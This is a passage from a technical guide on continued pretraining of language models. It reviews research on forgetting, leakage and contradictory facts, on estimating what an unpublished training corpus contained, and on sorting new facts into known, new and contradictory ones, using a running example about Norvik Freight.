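In the shorter training run, the losses were modest and not very specific to the attribute being trained, since accuracy on majors fell at least as far when the new facts concerned another attribute. With ten times the data, the model gave almost no correct answers about majors or universities when the new facts covered that attribute for new people. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of weight updates. Their training text was a string of questions and answers, so the experiment shows what next-token training can do, but not what training on ordinary documents does.

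Teams that update a model repeatedly also need the facts from one round to survive the next. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*. They trained each model on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answered every one correctly, and then trained it on a second dataset. When the second dataset also consisted of unfamiliar facts, accuracy on the first fell to an average of 39.8 per cent for trivia questions and 13.5 per cent for random codes. Training on chat, code or mathematics also displaced the facts, though less on average, with accuracy falling to 57.9 and 38.9 per cent. The results varied widely between datasets, even within mathematics. Accuracy on the trivia questions was 87.6 per cent after training on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only 9.4 per cent after training on GSM8K, a set of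 school-level word problems.

### False certainty and leakage

The experiments so far count answers that a model has lost. A model can also invent answers about things it has never met. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this in a very small transformer, with 44 million parameters outside its word embeddings, that they trained from scratch on invented biographies. A model that knows nothing about a person can do no better than guess according to how common each answer is. Its average loss then equals the entropy of the answers,

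$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where p(a) is the share of people with answer a. If 50 universities were equally common, H would be log 50, or about 3.9. A model that gave 90 per cent probability to one university at random and divided the rest among the others would have a loss of about 6.1, which is worse than honest guessing.

Zucchet and colleagues found that the model's loss on unseen people rose above H as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals. The false certainty therefore appeared during the original training, before anyone added new facts. The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had seen.

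They then trained the model further on new people. Within a few hundred steps it had lost much of what it knew about the old ones and had learned almost nothing about the new. Adding more new people made the loss steeper. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial loss. The result for PaLM 2-S was more encouraging, since stopping early avoided nearly all the harm. The difference may come from the size of the models, or from the biography model having seen no other kind of text. Unlike Dang and colleagues, they found that attention patterns stayed stable while the model lost knowledge.

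Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how learning a single new text affects a model's answers on unrelated topics. They generated 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words, each containing one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. One text names vermilion as the colour of joy. During ordinary training, they put a single text into each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. They then had the model continue unrelated openings about colours. After training on the joy text, the model was given an opening about the colour of polluted water, and its continuation described the water as often a muddy brown but said it can also be vermilion.

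They call this effect priming, and score it by how much the probability of the keyword w rises across a set of unrelated openings X_j:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{j}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid X_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid X_j)}\right]$$

The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand leaked into other answers, and more probable ones hardly did. The relationship held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three presentations spaced 20 batches apart. Keywords from one theme, such as colours, leaked much less into answers about another, such as jobs.

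To test whether surprise causes the leakage, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that leaked most, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. Median priming fell by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama, and the model still learned the original text. Discarding the largest 8 per cent of the weight updates reduced priming in PaLM 2 even more, by 96 per cent, but the researchers have no explanation for this.

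The score is a ratio, so a high score does not mean the model will often produce the word. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will still rarely appear. The keywords did not include personal names. Even so, "Ines Duarte" would be a very surprising answer before training, so a team that adds the document about Kestrel should check whether the model also names her as the head of other companies.

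### Contradictory facts

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared the effects of new and contradictory facts on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B, models from 2019 and 2021. They taught a model 2,000 facts, then added either 1,000 facts that contradicted nothing or 1,000 statements that contradicted facts the model had recently learned. In both conditions, they tested the model on the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the updates.

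After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, GPT-2 small still answered about 93 per cent of the original questions correctly. Contradictory facts did far more damage, reducing accuracy on the unrelated facts to below 60 per cent even when the researchers changed only 10 to 100 facts. Restricting the updates to neurons that earlier training had hardly used kept accuracy above 98 per cent with new facts, but accuracy still fell heavily with contradictory ones. The two larger models showed the same contrast between new and contradictory facts.

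One possible reason is that contradictory facts take longer to learn. With full fine-tuning, the model needed twice as many epochs to learn them, which gave it more time to lose unrelated knowledge. Clemente and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, with the same settings in both conditions. The model then learned fewer of the contradictory facts but still lost much of the unrelated knowledge, so longer training is not the whole explanation.

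This result would alarm the Norvik team, since a single batch of personnel changes could contain ten contradictory facts. But the models tested are old and mostly small, and they had learned the facts they had to unlearn only shortly before, through fine-tuning on single sentences, whereas the team's model learned Berg's name from varied web pages during pretraining. The experiment is a good reason to test a dozen contradictory facts on the team's model before training it on thousands, but it is weak evidence of how much that model will lose.

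In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to study how firmly a contradictory fact takes hold. For each of 24 false facts, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model with LoRA on next-token prediction, so the procedure resembles a small CPT run. The false facts ranged from claims about events after the model's cut-off to obvious errors about basic science.

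The researchers asked the model to repeat each fact and also tested whether it applied the fact in other tasks. If a model has really learned that people bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the new temperature should also appear in code it writes for a smart oven and affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. False events and subtle technical errors mostly survived these tests, but obvious falsehoods held up less well. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law had an intra-memory conflict, because it used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage.

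A change of chief executive is plausible, so Lind's appointment should be one of the easier contradictions to teach, given enough varied documents. The model would learn a mistake in the memo just as easily. The resulting belief may also be hard to change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models trained on documents about a fact were better at maintaining it when repeatedly challenged than models trained to accept whatever fact appears in a tagged part of the prompt.

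Slocum and colleagues also found that, without the web pages and a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model mentioned the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions. Their main tests covered the false fact and its consequences, whereas the experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-J measured what else the model lost. A model could therefore do well on Slocum and colleagues' tests and still be damaged in other ways.

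### Ordinary continued pretraining

Most teams train on whole documents instead of lists of facts. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tried to make this as easy for the model as possible. They used OLMo 7B, whose pretraining corpus is public, and picked 100 people and places from the Wikipedia pages in that corpus. For each person or place, they collected the main page and the pages that mentioned it most, 9,171 documents in all, and replaced them with their latest revisions. The new text therefore had the same source, style and subjects as what the model had already seen, and differed mainly in its facts. They trained with LoRA and, after every epoch, asked the model ten questions about each person or place.

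The training loss fell steadily, but the model's knowledge did not improve with it. In the best run, OLMo's average score, based on how many words of the correct answer it produced, rose from about 41 per cent to 49 per cent at epoch 2 and then declined. Llama 3.1 8B fluctuated around its starting score, and Llama 3.2 1B made gains but later lost them. Mousavi and colleagues counted a person or place as learned when the score on its ten questions reached 60 per cent, and many repeatedly rose above and fell below that threshold. Some of these changes are probably noise, because one different answer can be enough to move a score across the threshold.

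How often a name appeared in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned the updated facts about it. Scores for common names rose for a time and then fell back, while scores for rare names hardly rose in many runs. At OLMo's best checkpoint, scores had risen by 7 points for common names and 9 for rare ones. Putting the right page in the prompt instead raised scores by 15 and 28 points. The pages contained the answers and the model could use them, but for rare names training achieved only about a third of the gain from prompting.

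When the smallest model was trained for 100 epochs on the 100 main pages alone, its recall peaked between epochs 3 and 5 and then collapsed. Scores on tests of general knowledge and social reasoning also fell from the first epoch in most runs. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this, but also prevented nearly all learning. All three models had already been through instruction tuning, so training on plain documents may have weakened their ability to follow the questions as well as their knowledge of the facts.

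OLMo's learning was unstable even though each new document closely resembled one it had already seen, so instability does not require unfamiliar sources or styles. But the new data was still mismatched in frequency, because its 9,000 Wikipedia pages about 100 subjects covered a much narrower range than OLMo's whole corpus. The instability could still have come from a sudden change in which text appeared most often in training.

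Öncel and colleagues got much better results with broader data. They trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages from after each model's cut-off. They then tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news, and scored the answers with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight. The score rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cut-off and 0.027 for events before it. Average accuracy across 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, and the largest loss on any one test was 0.06.

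These net results use the best learning rate for each model, and the choice of rate matters a great deal. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.60 on true-or-false questions about earlier events before training, 0.57 after training at a learning rate of one in a million, and 0.47 at a rate ten times higher. A team that picks a common setting could therefore see much more damage from the same text. Some of the smaller models also had little accuracy to lose. OLMo2 1B started at 55 per cent on the same questions, not far above guessing.

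Öncel and colleagues explain the gains on earlier events as replay through return visits to old pages. This is plausible, but they had no comparison run without those visits. Such a run would show how much of the protection came from old pages and how much from other features of the data, such as its variety.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

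| Experiment | Old knowledge tested | Exposure to the new data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Facts from pretraining | Up to 50 epochs | Large loss late in training |
| Dang and colleagues, CPT runs | Facts taught shortly before | One epoch, with varying numbers of updates | Small to near-total loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Facts taught shortly before | Until the model had learned the second set | Large loss in most cases |
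| Clemente and colleagues | Facts taught shortly before | Until learned, in full fine-tuning | Small loss with new facts, large with contradictory ones |
| Öncel and colleagues | News events before the cut-off | Mostly one epoch | Small net gain |

Repetition matters, since PaLM 2-S lost little in its first few epochs and a great deal by the fiftieth. But repetition does not explain all the damage. Öncel and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 1B for seven epochs on their 6 billion tokens, a far longer run than most of the others, and its scores stayed about the same as after one epoch. The content of the data probably explains the difference. Web pages surround each new fact with plenty of familiar material, whereas the datasets that did the most damage contained little except unfamiliar facts.

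The name of the training method explains less of the damage. Next-token training produced some of the worst losses in the table, and OLMo's learning was unstable on ordinary documents. None of these experiments tests the same facts both as articles and as questions and answers.

Model size alone does not determine how much damage further training does either. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters forgot most of a set of trivia answers, while several with 1 billion were trained on web pages without a net loss. Dang and colleagues also confirmed their key fine-tuning results on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The biography model and GPT-2 small are tiny by current standards, so their results may exaggerate the danger.

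Two differences in measurement probably make the gap look wider. Most of the experiments that found heavy losses tested facts the model had learned only shortly before, which may be more fragile than facts that appeared in many forms during pretraining. These experiments also required the model to produce the right answer itself. Choosing between given answers is easier, so a model can pass a true-or-false or multiple-choice test on a fact it can no longer recall unaided. Neither kind of test would detect an error like vermilion water unless one of its questions happened to cover it.

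### Mismatch on its own

None of these experiments changes only the distribution of the text while holding the facts and the amount of training fixed. A few comparisons come close, but their results differ. Zucchet and colleagues trained their model further on only some of the people it had already learned about. This changed how often each person appeared but added no new facts, and the usual collapse did not occur. PaLM 2-S likewise retained its best-learned facts through 50 epochs of training on familiar facts. Mild mismatch therefore seems fairly safe when the data contains no new facts.

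In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on word problems wiped out nine-tenths of the trivia answers, even though the problems were not meant to teach new facts. Heavy forgetting therefore does not require unfamiliar facts. The word problems differed from the trivia in format, length and the kind of reasoning they required, but the experiment does not show which of these differences was responsible. Another set of mathematics problems did little damage.

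A cleaner experiment would start from a model with a public pretraining corpus, so that researchers could check which facts and styles it had seen. They would write a set of new facts in two styles, one common in the corpus and one absent from it, and do the same with a set of familiar facts. All four conditions would have equal numbers of tokens, updates and repetitions. If training on the familiar facts then did more damage in the unfamiliar style than in the common one, the difference would be the effect of mismatch alone.

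## Estimating what the unpublished corpus contained

A team without access to the corpus can read what the developer published about it, test the model for traces of it, and search open corpora that probably resemble it. These methods can show which sources the corpus included, how recent they were, or how often a name appeared, but they rarely show whether it contained a particular claim, such as "Anna Berg runs Norvik Freight."

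### Published documents

Technical reports and model cards, the short descriptions that accompany a release, seldom say what the training text was, as Islam and Zaman found. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required contents. For text, they include:

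- the amount of data, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more;
- the latest month in which the developer collected data;
- the name of each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public datasets used;
- the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, down to the top 10 per cent of all domains (small companies can list fewer).

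The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. Developers do not have to give the exact mix of sources. For data licensed from rights holders, they need only confirm that they used some and name its type, such as text or images. The Norvik team could learn from a summary that a shipping news site was a major source, but not which of its articles the developer used.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found only four published summaries, for the models SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria. It found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Under the template, a developer who modifies a model describes only the added data, so Bielik's summary does not cover Mistral's own training data. The search took place seven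 months before the EU began enforcing the summary requirement, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's law AB 2013 also requires summaries of training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that these may give a dataset's source and collection period but need not list individual works. xAI is challenging the law in court. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such laws leave developers' practices and standards hidden. This matters for further training because filtering, one of these practices, determines which of a site's pages reach the model.

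### Cutoff dates

Many developers state a knowledge cutoff date for their models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the release date is a firmer limit for a model with downloadable weights, because the weights do not change afterwards. If the Norvik team's model came out before March 2026, its pretraining corpus cannot have included news of Tomas Lind's appointment, whatever its stated cutoff.

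Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by asking it about dated events and finding when its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and applied an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. The paper lists OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024 and the model's own answer as September 2021.

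The performance of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell in two steps, slightly in February 2023 and sharply in May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may correspond to separate stages of training. Web pages about recent events have also had less time to accumulate, which could cause a decline well before data collection ended. Some models have learned to refuse questions about recent events, so a team should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

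In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month. They estimated a model's training cutoff as the first month in which its accuracy reached its later, lower level. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026 without a stated cutoff, reached that level in March 2026. But the method gave dates eight months apart for two Qwen3.5 models released within eight days of each other, with April 2025 for the 397-billion-parameter model and December 2025 for the 122-billion-parameter one. When the researchers resampled the questions, the second date ranged from February 2025 to January 2026. They found no significant decline in the 4-billion-parameter model.

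The cutoff date also depends on how it is defined. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) places it at the last quarter in which accuracy stays above the midpoint between its earlier level and chance. This would usually give an earlier date when accuracy declines slowly. In Li and colleagues' test, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy took from October 2025 to June 2026 to fall to its lower level. It reached that level in March for market movements but not until August for economic and policy news, so a general cutoff may be a poor guide to what a model knows about freight companies.

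### Dating a source by its versions

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate a separate date for each source. They take a page that has changed over time and find the version that the model predicts best. Their measure is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})\right)$$

where T is the number of tokens and the quantity in brackets is the average loss per token. A lower perplexity means a better prediction.

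The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they scored the first 512 tokens of every page, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the scores, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method mainly on models with open or well-described data so that they could check the results. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the models trained only on it had an effective cutoff in that same month. The RedPajama corpus includes a copy from March 2023, but its model had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. The researchers searched the corpus and found that over 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Web crawls pick up many old copies, and deduplication, which is meant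 to remove repeated text, often misses copies with small differences such as footnote numbers. The method had correctly identified the versions that dominated the corpus, while a user relying on the date of the official copy would have been wrong by almost four years. Llama 2 and Mistral, whose corpora are closed, also had early effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, but the researchers could not verify these.

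A model's choice of verb tense gives an estimated date for the corpus as a whole. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was more likely to follow than "was" or "were". Across 13 models without instruction training, that year differed from the corpus cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ends in December 2023, the verb-tense estimate was 2022 and the Wikipedia estimate was May 2019.

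The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Wikipedia method, which is meant to date one source. The page versions it uses also end eight months before the data cutoff of five of the models, so it could not have dated them correctly. A team could reasonably use verb tense to date the corpus and page versions to date a source it cares about.

### A page in four yearly versions

Suppose Norvik's Wikipedia page has versions from January 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024. All four name Berg as chief executive, but the first two list 12 ships in the fleet and the last two list 15. The developer of the team's model states a cutoff of December 2024.

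The team calculates the model's average loss per token on each of the four versions, then does the same with an older model that uses the same tokenizer. The older model's training data ended in 2020, so it cannot have seen any of the versions. The figures here are invented.

| Version | Loss, team's model | Perplexity, team's model | Loss, older model | Older model's loss minus team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
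| 2021 | 2.30 | 9.97 | 2.60 | 0.30 |
| 2022 | 2.21 | 9.12 | 2.58 | 0.37 |
| 2023 | 2.26 | 9.58 | 2.59 | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 2.35 | 10.49 | 2.66 | 0.31 |

The team's model has its lowest perplexity on the 2022 version, at exp(2.21) = 9.12. That version might have easier wording, so the team needs the older model for comparison. The 2022 version was slightly easier for the older model to predict too, but the team's model still has its largest advantage there. The 2024 version has the highest perplexity mostly because its wording is harder for both models to predict.

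The model's knowledge of the page therefore seems closest to the 2022 version, almost three years before the stated cutoff. It may have learned "12 ships" more firmly than "15 ships". If so, a company document that gives 15 would contradict the figure the model knows better. The comparison provides no evidence about Berg, because all four versions name her.

However, one page is weak evidence. Cheng and colleagues got consistent dates with 100 or more pages per month, but less consistent dates with 50. The team should repeat the calculation on at least 100 company pages and average the results. This would give a more reliable date for company pages in general, but Norvik's own page could still be an exception.

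### Proportions from the tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers often release it even when they keep the corpus private. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build such a tokenizer, a program starts with single bytes as tokens, finds the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore reflects which pairs were most common in the sample.

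Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to work out what the sample contained. In a simplified example, a sample contains only English and code. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 30 times per thousand pairs in English and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 0 times in English and 20 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, the share of English, α, must satisfy

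$$30\alpha + 5(1-\alpha) \geq 20(1-\alpha)$$

so English made up at least a third of the sample. In general, with categories i and merges t,

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \;\geq\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

where m_t is the pair merged at step t and c is how often a pair occurs in example text from category i after the earlier merges. Each merge narrows the possible shares further. Since the example text never matches the original exactly, a linear program finds the shares that violate these conditions least.

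The method was very accurate in tests where the researchers knew the mixture and had similar text to count. Its typical error was about 0.02 percentage points with five languages and about 1.3 points with five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. With ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia instead of the web text the tokenizers were built on.

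A more serious problem is that developers may build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. Hayase and colleagues inferred that the text used to build Llama 1's tokenizer was 23.1 per cent books and 11.3 per cent web text, whereas Meta reported that the model's training data was 4.5 per cent books and 82 per cent web text. For Llama 3, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. The added merges point to 48.5 per cent non-English text, but Meta reported only that such text made up more than 5 per cent of the model's training data. The OLMo developers reused a tokenizer built for GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. A tokenizer is therefore useful evidence of which languages its developer planned to support, but weak evidence of how much of the corpus came from books or the web.

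### Testing for a single document

Membership inference tests estimate whether a particular document was in the training data. They commonly use the probability the model assigns to the text, sometimes adjusted with a second model, as in the Norvik example. A document that appears once among trillions of tokens has little effect on the model. Hayase and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Duan and others in which many of these tests performed close to chance on deduplicated data.

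Differences in date can also make a membership test look more accurate than it is. If a researcher uses pages from before the cutoff as the "seen" documents and later pages as the "unseen" ones, the model will tend to give the later pages lower probabilities simply because they contain new names and events. A test that only detects new topics will then seem to detect membership. A fair evaluation needs seen and unseen documents from the same source and period, which usually requires an open corpus.

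Another approach is to give the model the opening of a document and see whether it continues word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on three models whose corpora could be searched, generating ten continuations from the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 training documents per corpus. Only 0.14 to 0.52 per cent of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. At these rates, a team that tried once with each of 100 documents from the corpus would probably get no such match, so getting none is very weak evidence that the documents were not in the corpus.

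A match is more informative, but only if the passage is distinctive. In three out of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as they did from document openings, and most of the unprompted text was repeated licences, code and templates. If a model continued a paragraph about Norvik's early history word for word, the team could be fairly confident that the corpus contained it, though perhaps as a copy on another website.

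### Counting names in an open corpus

The frequency of a name affects how well a model learns facts about it, so even a rough count is useful. A team can search an open corpus, such as Dolma or FineWeb, and scale the result by size:

$$\hat{n}_{\text{closed}} = n_{\text{open}} \times \frac{T_{\text{closed}}}{T_{\text{open}}}$$

Here n is the number of documents that mention the name and T is the size of each corpus in tokens. If 40 documents in Dolma (about 3 trillion tokens) mention Berg and Norvik together, the estimate for a closed corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 200 documents.

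This estimate assumes that both corpora mention the pair at the same rate. The rates may differ because developers collect data at different times, filter it differently and sometimes buy private text. Duplicates also distort the count. In RedPajama's web data, Cheng and colleagues found ten copies of the same text from the actor Adam Sandler's Wikipedia page, which another developer might have reduced to one.

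Ranking names by frequency requires the weaker assumption that names common in one corpus are also common in the other. Mousavi and colleagues used Dolma to divide people and places into common and rare, then applied the same groups to two Llama models with closed corpora. They justified this by citing evidence that modern corpora overlap substantially. Their results support the ranking. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60 per cent on questions about the common names and 44 per cent on the rare ones. OLMo, which had been trained on Dolma, scored 49 and 33 per cent, the same gap of 16 points. But the test covered only 100 people and places, all with Wikipedia pages, and it does not show that Dolma's counts apply to the closed corpora.

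If Kestrel Tooling never appears in Dolma, Ines Duarte's position is probably new to the model. The team cannot be certain, since the developer might have licensed a trade directory that lists her.

### What each method can settle

| Method | Source | Date | Frequency | Actual claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | Large public datasets and main web domains | Latest month of collection | No | No |
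| Release date | No | Latest possible date | No | Rules out knowledge of later events |
| Questions about dated events | No | Approximate, and varies by subject | No | Only for the events in the questions |
| Versions of the same pages | Suggests that copies were present | The version closest to the model's knowledge | Hints at which versions were most common | Weak evidence where versions differ |
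| Tokenizer | Languages and code, if the tokenizer and model used similar data | No | Shares of broad categories, on the same condition | No |
| Membership test | Weak evidence for one document | No | No | Weak evidence if the document states it |
| Word-for-word continuation | Strong evidence for a distinctive passage, if it succeeds | Only if the passage can be dated | No | Strong evidence if the passage states it |
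| Open corpus | Likely sources | No | Rough ranking of names | Shows what was on the web, but not what the developer kept |

A model may not have learned a claim even if the claim was in its corpus, so the team has to test the model directly for individual facts.

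## Sorting the new data into known, new and contradictory facts

Without the pretraining corpus, a team has to list the facts in its documents, ask the model about each one, and use the answers to sort the facts into known, new and contradictory. Known facts are fairly easy to identify, but separating new facts from contradictory ones is harder because the model answers wrongly in both cases.

### From documents to questions

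The team first breaks each document into single claims. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, did this with software that extracts a subject, a relation and an object from each sentence. From the Norvik memo, it might produce "Norvik Freight, chief executive, Tomas Lind". This format leaves out the date, so the team should also store when the claim was true, any limit on where it applies, and the source sentence. The memo also contains the claim that Anna Berg held the post until March 2026, most of which the model probably learned in pretraining.

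Many documents contain few facts worth testing. Kaplan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to flag which of 15,000 instruction-following examples contained factual knowledge, then generated short test questions only for those. The same approach should work on company documents, but a model can misread a sentence, so a person should check a sample of the extracted claims against the original documents.

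Each question should have exactly one right answer. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the questions that had several, about 4 per cent of their data. The team should ask "Who runs Norvik Freight?", which has one right answer on any given day, rather than "Who has run Norvik Freight?", which has at least two. It should ask the question without a date, then again for 2025 and for June 2026, because the dated answers help to show whether the model is mistaken or merely out of date. It should also vary the wording, since the model's answer can depend on it.

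### Contradictions among the new documents

The team should check whether its documents agree with one another before it questions the model. Comparing every pair among 10,000 claims would take about 50 million comparisons (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). Comparing only claims with the same subject and relation reduces this to a manageable number and catches most direct contradictions. It would miss contradictions between different relations, such as a company's founding date being later than its first delivery.

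Xue and colleagues looked for pairs of training examples with similar meanings and asked GPT-4 whether each example was correct. They deleted the examples it judged wrong. If it judged both examples in a pair correct, they kept both but put them in separate training batches. On a mixed set of question-answering data, deletion alone raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 82.3 to 83.8 per cent, separate batches alone to 84.5, and the two together to 85.1.

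The deletion rule is risky for private documents. GPT-4 was not trained on the Norvik memo and may have learned from the web that Berg runs the company, so it could delete the correct claim about Lind. Putting contradictory claims in separate batches does not remove the contradiction, because the model still trains on both answers and may give each some probability. If a 2025 memo names Berg and a 2026 memo names Lind, adding the dates to both claims resolves the contradiction.

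### Four levels of knowledge

The best-known method for testing what a model already knows is SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues developed for their experiments on PaLM 2-S. It asks the same question under ten different prompts, each starting with four solved questions of the same kind, such as the occupations of four other people, to show the model the format. It uses several prompts because the choice of solved questions can change the answer.

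Under each prompt, the model gives one greedy answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at random at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. This makes 170 answers per fact. For a question whose correct answer is a, the method calculates two shares:

$$P_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}[g_i = a], \qquad P_{\text{sampled}} = \frac{1}{160}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\mathbf{1}[s_{ij} = a]$$

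where g_i is the greedy answer under prompt i, s_ij is the j-th sampled answer under that prompt, and the indicator is 1 if the answer matches a and 0 otherwise. The two shares determine the level.

| Level | Rule | Example question and correct answer | Share of the dataset (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24 |
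| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23 |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17 |
| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36 |

The levels predict later performance well. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on several datasets and tested it on separate questions. At the best point of each run, it answered 95 to 99 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, 53 to 70 per cent of the MaybeKnown, 7 to 14 per cent of the WeaklyKnown and less than 2 per cent of the Unknown. They also tried a test that needs less computation, in which the model estimates the probability that a given answer is correct. This test was less reliable at identifying unknown questions. When both methods labelled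 the same share of questions as unknown, the model later answered many more of those labelled by this test correctly. Using fewer than ten prompts also made the Unknown label less reliable.

Questioning a model about 10,000 facts in this way requires 1.7 million short answers. A team can reduce that number by collecting the greedy answers first, because the sampled answers only matter when every greedy answer is wrong, as happened for 53 per cent of the facts in Gekhman and colleagues' data.

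### Why a failed answer does not prove ignorance

An Unknown label means that the model did not produce the expected answer in 170 attempts. It may still have learned the fact. One reason is that SLiCK accepts only exact matches, so a model that always writes a company's name differently from the documents will be marked wrong every time. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that SLiCK had marked wrong, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the expected one.

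The question may also be unclear. Several American towns are called Benedict. The expected answer to the example in the table was a county in Minnesota, but nothing in the question indicated that, and the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

Sampling can miss an answer that the model considers possible. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 10 per cent and a wrong one 90 per cent. The chance of sampling the right answer is then

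$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.012$$

and the chance of missing it 160 times in a row is (1 − 0.012)^160, or about 14 per cent. This assumes that the probabilities are the same under every prompt. About one in seven such facts would get the Unknown label, even though the model gave the right answer a one-in-ten chance.

SLiCK is also likely to make the opposite error and label a fact as known when the model is only guessing. If the model outputs "journalist" in one of every hundred samples regardless of who the question is about, it has an 80 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 160 samples. When "journalist" is the correct answer, SLiCK will then label the fact WeaklyKnown. The team can measure this guessing by asking the same questions about invented people.

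Kaplan and colleagues have since applied SLiCK to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Like Gekhman and colleagues, they used only questions with short answers. A claim that takes a paragraph to state, such as the terms of a contract, would need a different way of comparing the model's answer with the document.

### Telling new facts from contradictory ones

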